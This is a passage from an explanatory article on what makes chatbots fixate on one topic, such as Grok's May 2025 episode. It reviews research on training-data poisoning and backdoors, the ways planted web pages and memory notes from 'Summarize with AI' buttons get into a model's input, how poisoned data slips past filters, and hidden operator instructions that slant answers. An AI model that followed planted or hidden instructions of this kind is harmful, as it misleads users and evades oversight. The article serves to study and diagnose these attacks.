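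These models are tiny and old by current standards, and an attacker who must poison 1% of a fine-tuning set needs far more than a few stray web pages. Shu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's owner could use the same method, for instance to sell advertising. The behaviour would then result from an operator instruction built into the weights.

### An instruction that exists only in the weights

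Yan and colleagues went a step further and trained a model to act as though a hidden instruction were present, but only on chosen subjects. They call the invisible text a virtual prompt. If x is the user's request, p the virtual prompt and T the set of requests on the chosen subject, the attacker wants:

answer = the answer to "x + p", if x is in T
answer = the answer to "x", otherwise

In the main example, T contains requests about Joe Biden, and p is an instruction to use a subtly more negative tone. The attacker collects requests about Biden and has another model answer them with the instruction attached. The attacker then removes the instruction before adding the pairs to the training data, so the model has to learn it from how the answers read.

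The target was Alpaca, an early chatbot model with 7 billion weights that its developers had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Before poisoning, none of its answers about Biden were negative. The negative share was 26% with 26 poisoned examples, 40% with 52, and 44.5% with 520. The effect then levelled off, probably because some questions cannot be answered negatively. For the company OpenAI, 520 examples raised the negative share from 6% to 72%. For abortion, it rose only from 10% to 32%, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of existing text on that subject.

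When the researchers put the same instruction directly into the input of the clean Alpaca model, only 11% of its answers about Biden were negative. The stronger OpenAI model that had written the poisoned examples gave 44% negative answers under the visible instruction, almost the same as the poisoned Alpaca gave without it. Alpaca had evidently learned to reproduce the tone of its examples. A transcript from the poisoned model, which had no such instruction, would look like one from a better model with the instruction in its system prompt.

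These results also fit the rough rule about proportions. Fifty-two examples are 0.1% of the training set, but they may have been most of its examples about Biden. When the researchers used AutoPoison to spread 520 examples with the same instruction across all kinds of requests, the share of negative responses about Biden reached only 10.5%.

The poisoned models behaved almost normally on comparable subjects. In a second test, the researchers trained Alpaca to insert a harmless line of code into Python programs. It did so in 39.6% of Python answers but in only 3% of answers about Java, another programming language. This attack required more poisoned data than the one about Biden, and it worked less well on a larger model. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated the inserted line partly as noise because it was irrelevant to the request. If they are right, planting a fixation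 on an irrelevant topic would be harder than planting a slant on a relevant one.

Their threat model mostly assumes an outside attacker, but a footnote adds that the attacker could be the developer. A developer might plant a bias through training rather than a system prompt because users could extract the prompt and auditors could find it in the logs. Someone who searched the prompt for the cause of a trained-in bias would find nothing, whoever planted it.

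Filtering was a fairly good defence in 2023. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of each training example and discarded those with low scores, which removed most of the poisoned examples in most of their tests. The poisoned answers responded to an instruction that had since been removed, so they often didn't seem to quite fit the prompt that remained. Later attacks have made this defence look much weaker.

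### Preferences that pass through unrelated text

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model's preference passes to another through text that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model gets a system prompt about loving cats and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard anything that is not a plain list of numbers, so a person checking the training data would see only numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on what remains. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

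This sounds like an ideal way to plant a fixation, but the effect turns out to be fragile. It largely failed when the teacher and student came from different model families. Nief and colleagues also found that it depends on a cheap form of fine-tuning known as LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

W₀ is a block of original weights, and B and A are two much smaller blocks that training adjusts. α sets the strength of the correction, and r, the rank, limits how complex it can be. Preferences passed on best at intermediate ranks. They weakened or vanished when r was too low or too high, and vanished when the team trained all the weights.

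The wording of the system prompt mattered just as much. In one test, the team fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. During training, they used Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. With that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers to questions about animals. Without it, the figure fell to about 13%, not far above the reported baseline of 8.9%. In further tests with cats and eagles, the researchers traced most of the effect to the places where the word "Qwen" appears in the input, which means the model's own name had accidentally become a trigger.

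That finding makes it harder to infer a fixation's cause from when it starts. If a preference in the weights depends on particular words in the system prompt, an operator who rewrites the prompt for an unrelated reason could unknowingly switch it on or off. The fixation would then start within minutes of a prompt edit, even though it came from the training data. The evidence so far comes from favourite animals and similar preferences in fairly small models.

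Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, turned the idea into a more robust attack. Their teacher model wrote short answers to ordinary requests, rather than numbers, while a system prompt told it to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. After training on the rest, the student models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, named the target far more often when asked for their favourite president or country. The attack worked even when the teacher was Gemma, a Google model from a different family than the student.

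The team tried 11 ways of cleaning the data. In one, a second model received a full description of the attack and filtered out examples it identified as poisoned, but GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 64% of its answers after training on the remaining data. In another, a second model paraphrased every answer, and the figure was 60%. Models trained on clean data almost never named Reagan. In the main tests, no filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples.

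The attack has a large practical drawback because the team used entirely poisoned datasets except when testing mixtures. In the mixtures, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. Draganov and colleagues note the contrast with the result for backdoors. The contrast would make sense if clean examples compete with an untriggered behaviour but have little effect on a triggered one. An attacker who slipped a few hundred untriggered poisoned examples into a large fine-tuning set would probably achieve little.

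They also built a version in which a mention of Reagan triggered the models' preference for Catholicism. When auditors asked simple questions of the model whose preference needed no trigger, a judge found something odd in every evaluation, compared with 30% for a clean model. The same questioning was much less effective on the model with the trigger.

All these tests measured which favourite a model named when asked, not whether it would bring up Reagan in an answer about drying paint, and a strong preference need not lead to unprompted mentions. It is also unclear how the preference transfers. Draganov and colleagues suspect that during pretraining, models pick up common associations between a target and subtle habits of wording. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) is one attempt to find the responsible features. Similar transfer occurs in models that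 handle images, but *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that its strength varied with the animal, the model and the way the teacher chose its numbers, so an attacker could not count on it for a topic of their choice.

### What a poisoned chatbot would look like

These experiments suggest that a fixation caused by poisoned training data would begin when the operator deploys new weights, so its start date should match a model update and need not match anything in the news. Backdoors are the exception, because they appear to begin when people start using the trigger. Researchers have built backdoors that respond to events that happened after the model was trained, so a poisoned model could in principle change its behaviour in the week of a big story, but only when something in the input pointed to that story.

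How widely the topic appears would depend on what the poisoned examples had in common. If they covered all kinds of questions, the topic would appear in all kinds of answers, for every user and in fresh conversations. It would probably appear in a fairly steady fraction of answers, and the model would often work it in smoothly. If the examples shared a subject, only answers on that subject would change. For poisoning to make a chatbot raise the same topic in nearly every answer, a very large share of the training examples would have to be poisoned, or some common feature of the input, such as the system prompt, would have to act as a trigger.

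Persistence is probably the most useful of these signs. A fixation in the weights should last until the operator replaces or retrains them, which usually takes days or longer, though a new line in the system prompt may hide part of it. When Yan and colleagues added a request for accurate, unbiased answers, it had almost no effect on the poisoned Alpaca. On a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, it cut the share of negative replies about Biden from 29% to 12%, but a clean version of that model was negative only 0.5% of the time. A fixation that disappears completely within hours is therefore more likely to have come from the prompt or from retrieved text, unless the operator restored older weights, blocked the replies or removed wording that triggered it.

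The evidence that anyone could do this to a commercial chatbot is indirect. In every experiment described here, the researchers poisoned models they were training themselves. Some were commercial models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, but the researchers altered only private copies. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because their backdoors did not have to survive a developer's full training process. The experiments therefore cannot show how often poisoning happens in practice. Users' reports would not settle this either, because people would quickly notice a chatbot that kept mentioning lead pipes but would not notice a backdoor if nobody had typed its trigger word.

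## How poisoned search results and stored documents can do it

An attacker who plants text for a chatbot to look up does not have to wait for a new model or get past a developer's training filters. In 2026, a BBC journalist put one page on his own website and within a day had changed what Google and ChatGPT told people. But planted pages usually affect only the questions they match, so they are a poor explanation for a chatbot that raises one topic whatever people ask it.

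### How a passage gets into the input

Engineers call the usual arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Suppose again that a customer asks the hardware retailer's chatbot how long a paint takes to dry. The software first turns the question into a search. For a document store, it typically uses an encoder, a model that converts a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software has already converted every passage in the store, so it can now score each one against the question:

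score(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

Q is the question, T is a passage, and f and g are the encoders for questions and passages (sometimes the same encoder). Sim measures how alike two lists of numbers are, for example by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. The software ranks the passages by score and copies the top few, often five in research set-ups, into the model's input before the question. The model then writes its answer.

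A chatbot that searches the web goes through similar stages. The main differences are that the model may write its own search terms or skip the search, and that a search engine also uses factors such as a site's reputation.

A planted passage therefore has to outscore at least one genuine passage that would otherwise have made the top five. That is hard if hundreds of good pages answer the question, but if hardly anybody has written about the subject, almost any page that mentions it will get in. Researchers call such a gap a data void.

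### Being retrieved and being believed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions for a successful attack. The software must retrieve the planted passage, and the model must then base its answer on it. A passage that never reaches the input cannot affect the answer, so the chance of success is a product:

P(success | question) = P(retrieved | question) × P(believed | question, retrieved)

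"Believed" here only means that the model puts the passage's content into its answer.

Suppose a rival posts a review on the retailer's site that urges customers to check for lead pipes before painting a bathroom. For a question about paint, the review might have a 40% chance of being retrieved, and the model might use it half the time when it is. The answer would then have a 20% chance of mentioning lead pipes. For a question about garden chairs, the chance of retrieval might be only 0.2%, so the chance of a mention would be 0.1%. If 100 of the next 1,000 questions are about paint, about 20 of those answers would mention lead pipes, compared with about one of the other 900.

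Customers who ask about paint would think the chatbot was obsessed with plumbing, and hardly anyone else would notice. The second factor would probably also be lower for garden chairs, because a model is less likely to use an irrelevant passage, so the real difference could be larger.

### The PoisonedRAG experiments

Zou's team built each planted text from two parts, one for each condition. In the simplest version, the first part was an exact copy of the target question, because no other text would resemble it more closely. The second part was a false story of about 30 words that GPT-4 wrote to support a chosen wrong answer. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the story described Tim Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI.

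The researchers used three public collections of questions, each with a database of between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts. They took 100 questions with a single factual answer from each collection and added five planted texts per question to its database. The software retrieved five texts for each question. With PaLM 2, then a leading Google model, the chosen wrong answer appeared for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. Without the attack, the system answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly.

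They also tested texts that met only one of the conditions. These are the results for the first collection, Natural Questions:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | Questions given the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters tuned to match many questions | 99% | 1% |
| The false story alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question plus the false story | 96% | 97% |

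The software always retrieved a copy of the question, but the copy contained no claim for the chatbot to repeat. The story was convincing, but the software often ranked genuine passages above it.

The 97% figure may not carry over to the open web, where planted and genuine pages compete. The attackers planted five texts and the software retrieved five, so the model usually had nothing else to read. The false story alone is a closer match to open-web conditions, and it still succeeded 69% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and claims better results than earlier attacks.

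The experiments used old models, and the attackers knew the exact wording of each question in advance. The experiments also measured wrong answers to the question asked, such as naming the wrong chief executive, rather than whether the chatbot changed the subject.

### Planted pages on live services

The BBC journalist, Thomas Germain, described his test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited a South Dakota contest he had invented. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims to anyone who asked. He wrote another article, this one about traffic officers who excel at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for the subject during their conversation, Google's AI summary described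 a fictitious Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland.

Retraining was unlikely to have produced the hot dog result within a day, so the services had almost certainly looked the page up. Germain had also picked a subject on which no genuine page could compete with his. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a rival article that put herself first, but it failed. Germain thought this was mainly because other pages now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article debunking it, so debunking a planted story can apparently help software find it.

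*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) gives better evidence of how often such attacks work than one journalist's test can. Its researchers invented ten topics, such as a smart-home device, and published one post about each on YouTube and on the Chinese sites Sohu and CSDN. The posts contained made-up details that could serve as markers. The researchers then asked ten AI search services three questions about each topic every day for a week, collecting 2,100 answers.

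For the smart-home device, 47 of 210 answers (22.4%) cited the planted material and 35 (16.7%) contained a marker. If all the answers with markers also had citations, the two factors in the formula are roughly 0.224 for retrieval and 35 ÷ 47 = 0.74 for belief. These estimates are rough because a service can read a page without citing it. All the citations came from three of the ten services. DeepSeek cited planted material for none of the ten topics, and another topic failed on every service, apparently because the services misread or altered its name. Getting the planted pages retrieved was evidently harder than getting them believed, even for subjects with no genuine pages.

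### When the effect could spread to unrelated questions

Poisoned search results or stored documents could cause a fixation like Grok's in May 2025 only if the planted text entered the model's input even when users asked about unrelated topics, such as puppies and baseball. This could happen in a few ways.

An attacker might write a passage that ranks highly for almost any question. The random characters in the experiments of Zou and colleagues did this, but they did not affect the model's answers because they contained no usable claim. An attacker could try adding an instruction, such as an order to mention lead pipes. On the models of the time, an instruction in retrieved text to give a particular answer to a particular question succeeded for 62% of the Natural Questions targets. Zou's team did not test combining an instruction with the random characters. Tuning the characters also requires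 the encoder's weights, and a filter that measures perplexity should catch them easily.

A small document store makes this much easier. If the retailer's store holds only ten passages and the software always copies five of them, an irrelevant review will often reach the input without any tuning. A service can avoid this by setting a minimum score for retrieval.

Posts in a shared thread don't have to rank in a search to reach the chatbot, because the software adds earlier posts to the input whatever the latest question is. A single post about lead pipes could affect every later answer in that thread, including answers to other people. This was part of the problem in July 2025, when Grok copied the tone of the posts around it. The effect should not appear in other threads, so anyone collecting screenshots needs to record which thread each one came from.

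Stored memories can carry planted text across a user's separate conversations. Microsoft (2026) described a common way to plant them. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, which opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant obeys, it saves a note that can influence later conversations, when the user may no longer remember the button.

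Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different messages of this kind in links from email traffic. They came from 31 real businesses, rather than criminal groups, in fields including health, finance and law. Some were written to store whole paragraphs of advertising. Free software for making the buttons is marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft counted attempts but gave no success rate. It said that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported earlier no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot. Many of the messages also covered only one subject, such as cryptocurrency, so even a successful one would mostly affect answers about that subject. A badly written note ("always mention lead pipes") could produce a general fixation, but only for the person whose assistant had stored it. For hundreds of strangers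 to see the same fixation on the same day, an attacker would have had to get the note into the memory of each person's assistant.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Even when a chatbot links to the page it used, people can disagree about whether anyone poisoned its search results. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. By one estimate, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people read them, and one of its English sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

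The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suggested in February 2025 that the real audience was software, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM means large language model). Its researchers were fairly careful about motive, describing a "potential intent" to make chatbots reproduce propaganda in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

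NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, went further the following month. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, wrote that NewsGuard had "confirmed" a deliberate effort to infiltrate the data that chatbots retrieve. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported little evidence of grooming and blamed gaps in reliable coverage. The two tests were about the same size:

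| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2) |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in 3 ways | 13 questions, each asked 4 times in Manchester and 4 times in Bern |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 33.55% | 5% (21 answers) |
| Answers that linked to the Pravda network | 12% (56 answers) | 8% (34 answers) |

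The two teams' rates for false claims differ by a factor of more than six, but both teams found Pravda pages among the chatbots' sources about one time in ten. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the chatbots did with those pages, which depends heavily on the questions and the scoring.

NewsGuard put each claim to the chatbots in three styles, according to the full text kept by the AI Incident Database (2025). One was a neutral question. Another assumed the claim was true, as in "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" (he did not). The third was a deliberate attempt to get misinformation, sometimes with instructions for evading the chatbot's safeguards. The 33.55% combines all three and includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues asked only yes-or-no questions and counted an answer as supporting a claim only if it confirmed it. They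 also ran their test in April, after NewsGuard's report appeared, so the companies may already have fixed some of the problems.

The argument for data voids rests on which questions led to Pravda links. Three questions were about well-known claims that many news organisations had debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. None of the 96 answers to these questions linked to the network. Five questions from NewsGuard's report produced 14 links in 160 answers. Another five, which closely followed obscure Pravda stories such as one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, produced 20 links in 160 answers. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have brought up Pravda links across all kinds of questions.

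This is good evidence that ordinary users were unlikely to meet Pravda material, but weak evidence about whether anyone planted it. A planted page is most likely to outrank genuine ones where those are scarce, so deliberate retrieval-time poisoning should show the same concentration on obscure questions. One answer can involve both grooming, which is why somebody published the page, and a data void, which is why it got through. Sadeghi herself made a similar connection in *AI and Data Voids* (2025), which describes propaganda as exploiting such gaps.

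Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids. They doubt that this one did, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is a reasonable argument against targeting, but it doesn't rule out a cruder strategy of publishing everything and expecting some of it to fill data voids.

NewsGuard's evidence of intent is all about the publishers. The network had very few readers and tried to rank well in searches, which suggests that people were not its main audience. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The 450 answers themselves are not evidence of intent, because they would have looked the same if the network had been built to earn advertising money.

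Neither explanation fully accounts for the results. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims in the later study, yet it never linked to a Pravda page. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda links, mostly while questioning or debunking the claim. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini may have retrieved other pages that carried the same stories, learned the claims in training, or guessed "yes". The researchers could not see the retrieved text, and nobody tested whether removing the Pravda pages from the searches would change the answers.

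Material from the network could also enter chatbots through training. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found about 40,000 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl, up from 37 a year earlier. Many developers use this public web archive for pretraining. DFRLab could not test whether models had memorised the pages, because the large open model it used had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most of them existed. The same model completed an older article from the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word. It could not do this for a different Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so models do not necessarily learn what is in the archive.

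None of this research found a chatbot fixated on a topic. Every question was already about Ukraine, NATO or a related claim, and the chatbots answered some well and others badly. Millions of articles could make a chatbot give wrong answers about laboratories in Armenia without making it mention those laboratories when asked about paint.

### Signs of retrieval-time poisoning

Retrieved text can change a chatbot's outputs within hours of someone publishing a page, without a new model or an edit to the system prompt. The change can easily coincide with news about a subject, because that is when people publish and search for pages on it. The timing can therefore look much like that of a change caused by an operator instruction.

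The range of questions that bring up the topic is usually more informative. The topic should appear in answers to questions that resemble the planted text and disappear when a user rewords the question enough to bring up different pages. It should also depend more on the search system than on the model, so two services built on the same model could behave differently. Answers may repeat odd details from the planted page, such as an invented name, and may link to it. A missing link proves little, because services do not always list every source they retrieve. Someone with access to the service's records could check which passages the model received.

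The effect should end when the page disappears, when better pages outrank it, or when the operator blocks the site. DFRLab says the option of blocking makes this kind of poisoning easier to fix than training-time poisoning, which requires expensive retraining. But blocking can be slow, because the Pravda network keeps adding new addresses and its stories also appear on the sites it copies from.

A poisoned memory looks different, because it follows one user from subject to subject and is absent when somebody else asks the same question.

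All of these signs would be the same if the page's author wasn't trying to influence a chatbot, as when Grok 4 searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme about itself.

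## How an operator's deliberate change produces a fixation

A line in the system prompt reaches the model with every question, so one badly worded sentence can make a chatbot raise a topic with all its users within minutes. A planted web page, by contrast, can affect an answer only if the chatbot's software retrieves it. Operators can also train a topic into the model's weights or amplify the topic inside the model while it answers. These methods take more preparation, and the resulting fixation may look more like the effect of poisoning than of an edited prompt.

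### One line in front of every question

For a planted passage, the chance of success was the probability of retrieval multiplied by the probability that the model then uses the passage. The software always includes the system prompt, so the probability of retrieval becomes 1:

P(topic | question) = 1 × P(model follows the line | question)

Suppose the hardware retailer's sales manager adds the line "Always mention our lead-pipe replacement service." The model might follow it in 40% of answers about paint and 30% of answers about garden chairs. In the earlier example, where a rival planted a review, the corresponding rates were 20% and 0.1%. The model may still be less likely to follow the line when the question is unrelated to it, but the line is in the input whatever the customer asks.

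Models follow such lines because developers train them to, and many system prompt rules are meant to apply whatever the user asks. 404 Media gives the example of Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2023 with instructions to keep its answers short and decline to make hurtful jokes. A model that has learned to apply rules like these everywhere may do the same with a stray line about lead pipes.

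The effect starts with the first question sent with the new text, because the model doesn't need retraining. It ends just as quickly when the operator deletes the line, although earlier replies in a long conversation may keep the topic going for a while. While the line remains, complaining to the chatbot does little good. According to The Decoder, Grok wrote in one exchange in May 2025 that its off-topic replies were "not ideal" and then brought up South Africa again. If xAI's account of an edited prompt is right, the software was adding the same text before each new reply.

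This speed makes the system prompt a convenient place for repairs. Platformer reports that the technology writer Drew Breunig reviewed the 17,000-word prompt of Anthropic's Claude and found many repairs that he called "hotfixes". One stated that Trump was president, because the model's knowledge ended in October 2024. Hotfixes are operator instructions too, and many are harmless. Companies edit their prompts so often that an edit shortly before a problem appeared is weak evidence that the edit caused it, until somebody reads what changed.

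### How an instruction for one subject spreads

An instruction can spread to unrelated questions when its wording does not limit it to a subject. The retailer's manager could write either of these lines:

- "If a customer asks about plumbing, mention that we replace lead pipes."
- "Lead pipes are dangerous. Mention that we replace them."

A new shop assistant would probably treat them the same way, since a customer asking about garden chairs doesn't want a plumbing advertisement. The model may also infer the missing condition. But other rules in the prompt apply to everything, so it may instead mention lead pipes in every answer.

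One of Grok's replies on 14 May looks like it came from this kind of ambiguity. According to Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025), a user asked where a photograph of a grassy landscape was taken. Grok answered that the image was "likely not tied to South Africa's farm attack debate" and that it could not identify the place. It discussed farm attacks anyway, calling them the "broader topic implied". Neither the question nor the photograph implied that topic, so other text in the input probably did. We can't tell from the reply whether that text was in the system prompt or in something the software had retrieved.

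A general rule can also affect topics its author didn't have in mind. Later that month, Grok's prompt included instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", according to *For hours, chatbot Grok wanted to talk about a 'white genocide'* (2025), a report from Australia's ABC republished by NZCity. Grok had also called itself "skeptical" when it cast doubt on the number of Holocaust victims. Perhaps it had applied a rule meant for doubtful news reports to a thoroughly documented historical fact. But the only evidence is one shared word, and it is unclear whether the rule was already in the prompt when Grok wrote the reply. xAI blamed a "programming error", according to the ABC report, but that explanation is too vague to identify the cause.

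### Raising a claim and then disputing it

Many of Grok's replies brought up the "white genocide" claim and then cited courts and official figures against it. This would be strange behaviour for a model that had come to believe the claim, but it makes sense if the prompt pushed one way and the weights pushed the other. A model has to mention a claim in order to endorse it:

P(endorse) = P(mention) × P(endorse | mention)

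An instruction can easily make a model mention a subject. The model's weights, which reflect the news reports and court rulings it trained on, also affect what it says next. Suppose an instruction raises the probability that the model mentions a claim from almost nothing to 60%, but the model endorses the claim in only one of every six mentions. Then 10% of all answers endorse the claim, and 50% mention it but dispute it or leave it open.

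In a reply that Fortune quotes, Grok advised someone playing a video game to make friends instead of fighting, then turned to South Africa. It wrote that courts dismiss "white genocide" as a myth, but also that "the truth is murky". The first statement fits what Grok had said about the claim in March. An instruction may have caused the second, though models also hedge on political subjects without one.

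Grok itself gave a similar explanation. In *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, Landymore quotes it telling a user that its instruction "conflicts with my design to provide truthful, evidence-based answers". But Grok also cited users' posts and news reports as evidence of tampering, so it may only have been repeating outsiders' theories.

The pattern counts somewhat against training-time poisoning. People who plant documents to spread a claim usually assert it in them, so training on those documents should change the model's opinion as well as its choice of subject. Poisoning changed the Alpaca model's opinion of Joe Biden, for example. However, retrieved posts could produce the same pattern as a prompt, because they also leave the weights unchanged.

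### The reported reproduction

If an instruction caused Grok's replies, a similar instruction should produce similar replies in a test. In a June 2025 article for The Conversation, James Foulds, Phil Feldman and Shimei Pan, computer scientists at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, wrote that independent researchers had produced such replies by starting prompts with text that told the model to "always regard the claims of 'white genocide' in South Africa as true" and to "cite chants like 'Kill the Boer.'" The article describes the results only as "similar responses" and does not name the researchers or the model, or say how many questions the researchers asked.

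No write-up of these tests appears to be public, and the quoted text closely matches text from a different source. After the May episode, xAI published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and let outsiders propose changes. NZCity reports that a user called ExistentialEnso proposed adding the same two sentences, without the word "the" before "claims". An xAI engineer accepted the proposal, but the company reversed it before it took effect on X. ExistentialEnso said this showed that xAI still had no effective safeguards.

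An outsider therefore seems to have written the text after the episode, so it is not good evidence of what the secret line from 14 May contained. Researchers may have tested the text, or Foulds and his co-authors may have misunderstood an account of the GitHub proposal.

Even a well-documented reproduction would show only that an instruction can produce such replies. Poisoned fine-tuning can also produce a fixation, as the experiment with McDonald's showed, so a reproduction alone could not identify the cause of a particular case. It would still answer the objection that a line of text is too weak to make a chatbot ignore people's questions.

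A convincing test would ask the same version of Grok the same questions, all unrelated to South Africa, with and without the added text. It would count how often Grok mentioned South Africa and how often it then disputed the claim. The second count matters because the quoted text instructs the model to treat the claim as true. People who asked the live Grok about puppies and dog shows on 14 May confirmed that the behaviour was real, but they did not test any explanation of it.

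Foulds and his co-authors also assert that people with access to the prompt used it to produce propaganda, although they concede that the prompt's details are unknown and that xAI has never given a motive.

### The February 2025 prompt

The wording of the February 2025 instruction to Grok is public: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Nolan, X users could find the line about a week after the release of Grok 3 because xAI let them see Grok's prompts.

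Babuschkin confirmed the line on X and said the employee responsible had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He also presented the episode as a success for open prompts, saying "the system is working as it should". But the review came from users, after the line was in service.

This instruction made Grok leave something out of its answers on one subject rather than causing a fixation. Such an omission is much harder to notice than a mention of farm murders in a reply about baseball. If users had been unable to read the prompt, they might have assumed that Grok had weighed the sources and decided not to name Musk or Trump. Operator instructions that cause fixations are therefore probably a small and unusually clumsy minority.

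Published prompts are only useful if they are complete. When xAI explained Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025, it blamed a prompt that included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out that this text was missing from xAI's published prompt history, and criticised the company for updating it by hand.

An operator can also put an instruction somewhere other than the chatbot's system prompt. During the May episode Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, suggested that a separate model had received the instruction. In his theory, that model searched X and the web, then passed Grok a "Post Analysis" that kept referring to white genocide. Landymore reports that Fraser relied on replies in which Grok mentioned such an analysis. That is weak evidence, and xAI later said the change was to the response bot's prompt. But if a company did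 set up its service this way, somebody who read the chatbot's system prompt would not find the instruction there.

### Fine-tuning on chosen answers

An operator who controls a model's training can also put the topic into the weights. Staff write or generate answers that treat the topic the way they want, then fine-tune the model on those answers. Riedl told 404 Media that a company could also use reinforcement learning, the kind of scoring OpenAI described for ChatGPT, giving higher scores to answers that used the new pattern appropriately.

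The training works the same way as with poisoned examples, but the operator chooses the whole training set, while an outsider can rarely supply more than a tiny share of it. If 1,000 of 5,000 examples bring up lead pipes in answers about other topics, the model should do so in roughly 20% of its answers.

The method is slower than editing a prompt, and its results are harder to predict. Guzdial said it is "not actually easy" to make a model spread one person's ideology quickly. He told 404 Media that even correcting a single false claim, such as that people need to eat a stone a day, would be slow and technically difficult.

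Andrew Berry, of the University of Technology Sydney, told the ABC about a subtler method, in which a billionaire owner could have staff collect training data from some news sources and leave out others. This might tilt a model's opinions but would be unlikely to make it bring up politics in answers about baseball. Berry welcomed xAI's decision to publish its prompts but said this revealed only a little, because users still could not see what data the company had chosen.

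### Golden Gate Claude

The altered Claude that Riedl compared with Grok, which Anthropic released in May 2024, involved a different kind of change. As a model answers, it computes long lists of numbers called activations from its input and weights. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how researchers had found millions of "features" in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a combination of neurons, the units that produce these numbers, that becomes active when the input involves a particular concept. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the researchers turned it up. In simplified form:

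new activations = old activations + k × bridge direction

The bridge direction is a list of numbers that represents the feature, and k controls how strongly the software adds it. The software does this while the model answers, whatever the question, so the model computes its next words as though the bridge were highly relevant.

Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours. When users asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When they asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually described the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) describes asking the model to name a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", and the reason given was the bird's orange colour.

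In all of these answers, the bridge was part of the response to the question. An amplified feature influences the whole answer, and the input contains no separate instruction that the model could follow by adding a paragraph at the end. Amplification also does not give the model a claim to accept or reject. Amplifying the concept of "white genocide" might make a model raise the subject constantly while still denying that any genocide is happening. Grok's tendency to dispute the claim therefore does not rule out amplification, although its abrupt changes of subject are evidence against it.

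Once an operator has found the right feature, amplifying it only requires changing a setting, which could start or stop a fixation as quickly as editing the prompt. A sudden start therefore rules out amplification only if the operator had not already found the feature.

### Speed, scope and traces

The times below are rough estimates for a company that already runs its own model.

| | Line in the system prompt | Fine-tuning on chosen answers | Amplified feature |
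|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Minutes | Days to weeks | A research project to find the feature, then minutes |
| Start | The first question after deployment | The release of new weights | The first question after the setting changes |
| How to undo it | Delete the line | Restore the old weights or retrain | Reset the setting |
| Scope | Every question sent with that prompt, unless the wording narrows it | Depends on the examples and how far the model generalises from them | Most questions |
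| Typical answer | Often a normal answer with a separate passage added | Often a smooth mention | The topic merged into the answer |
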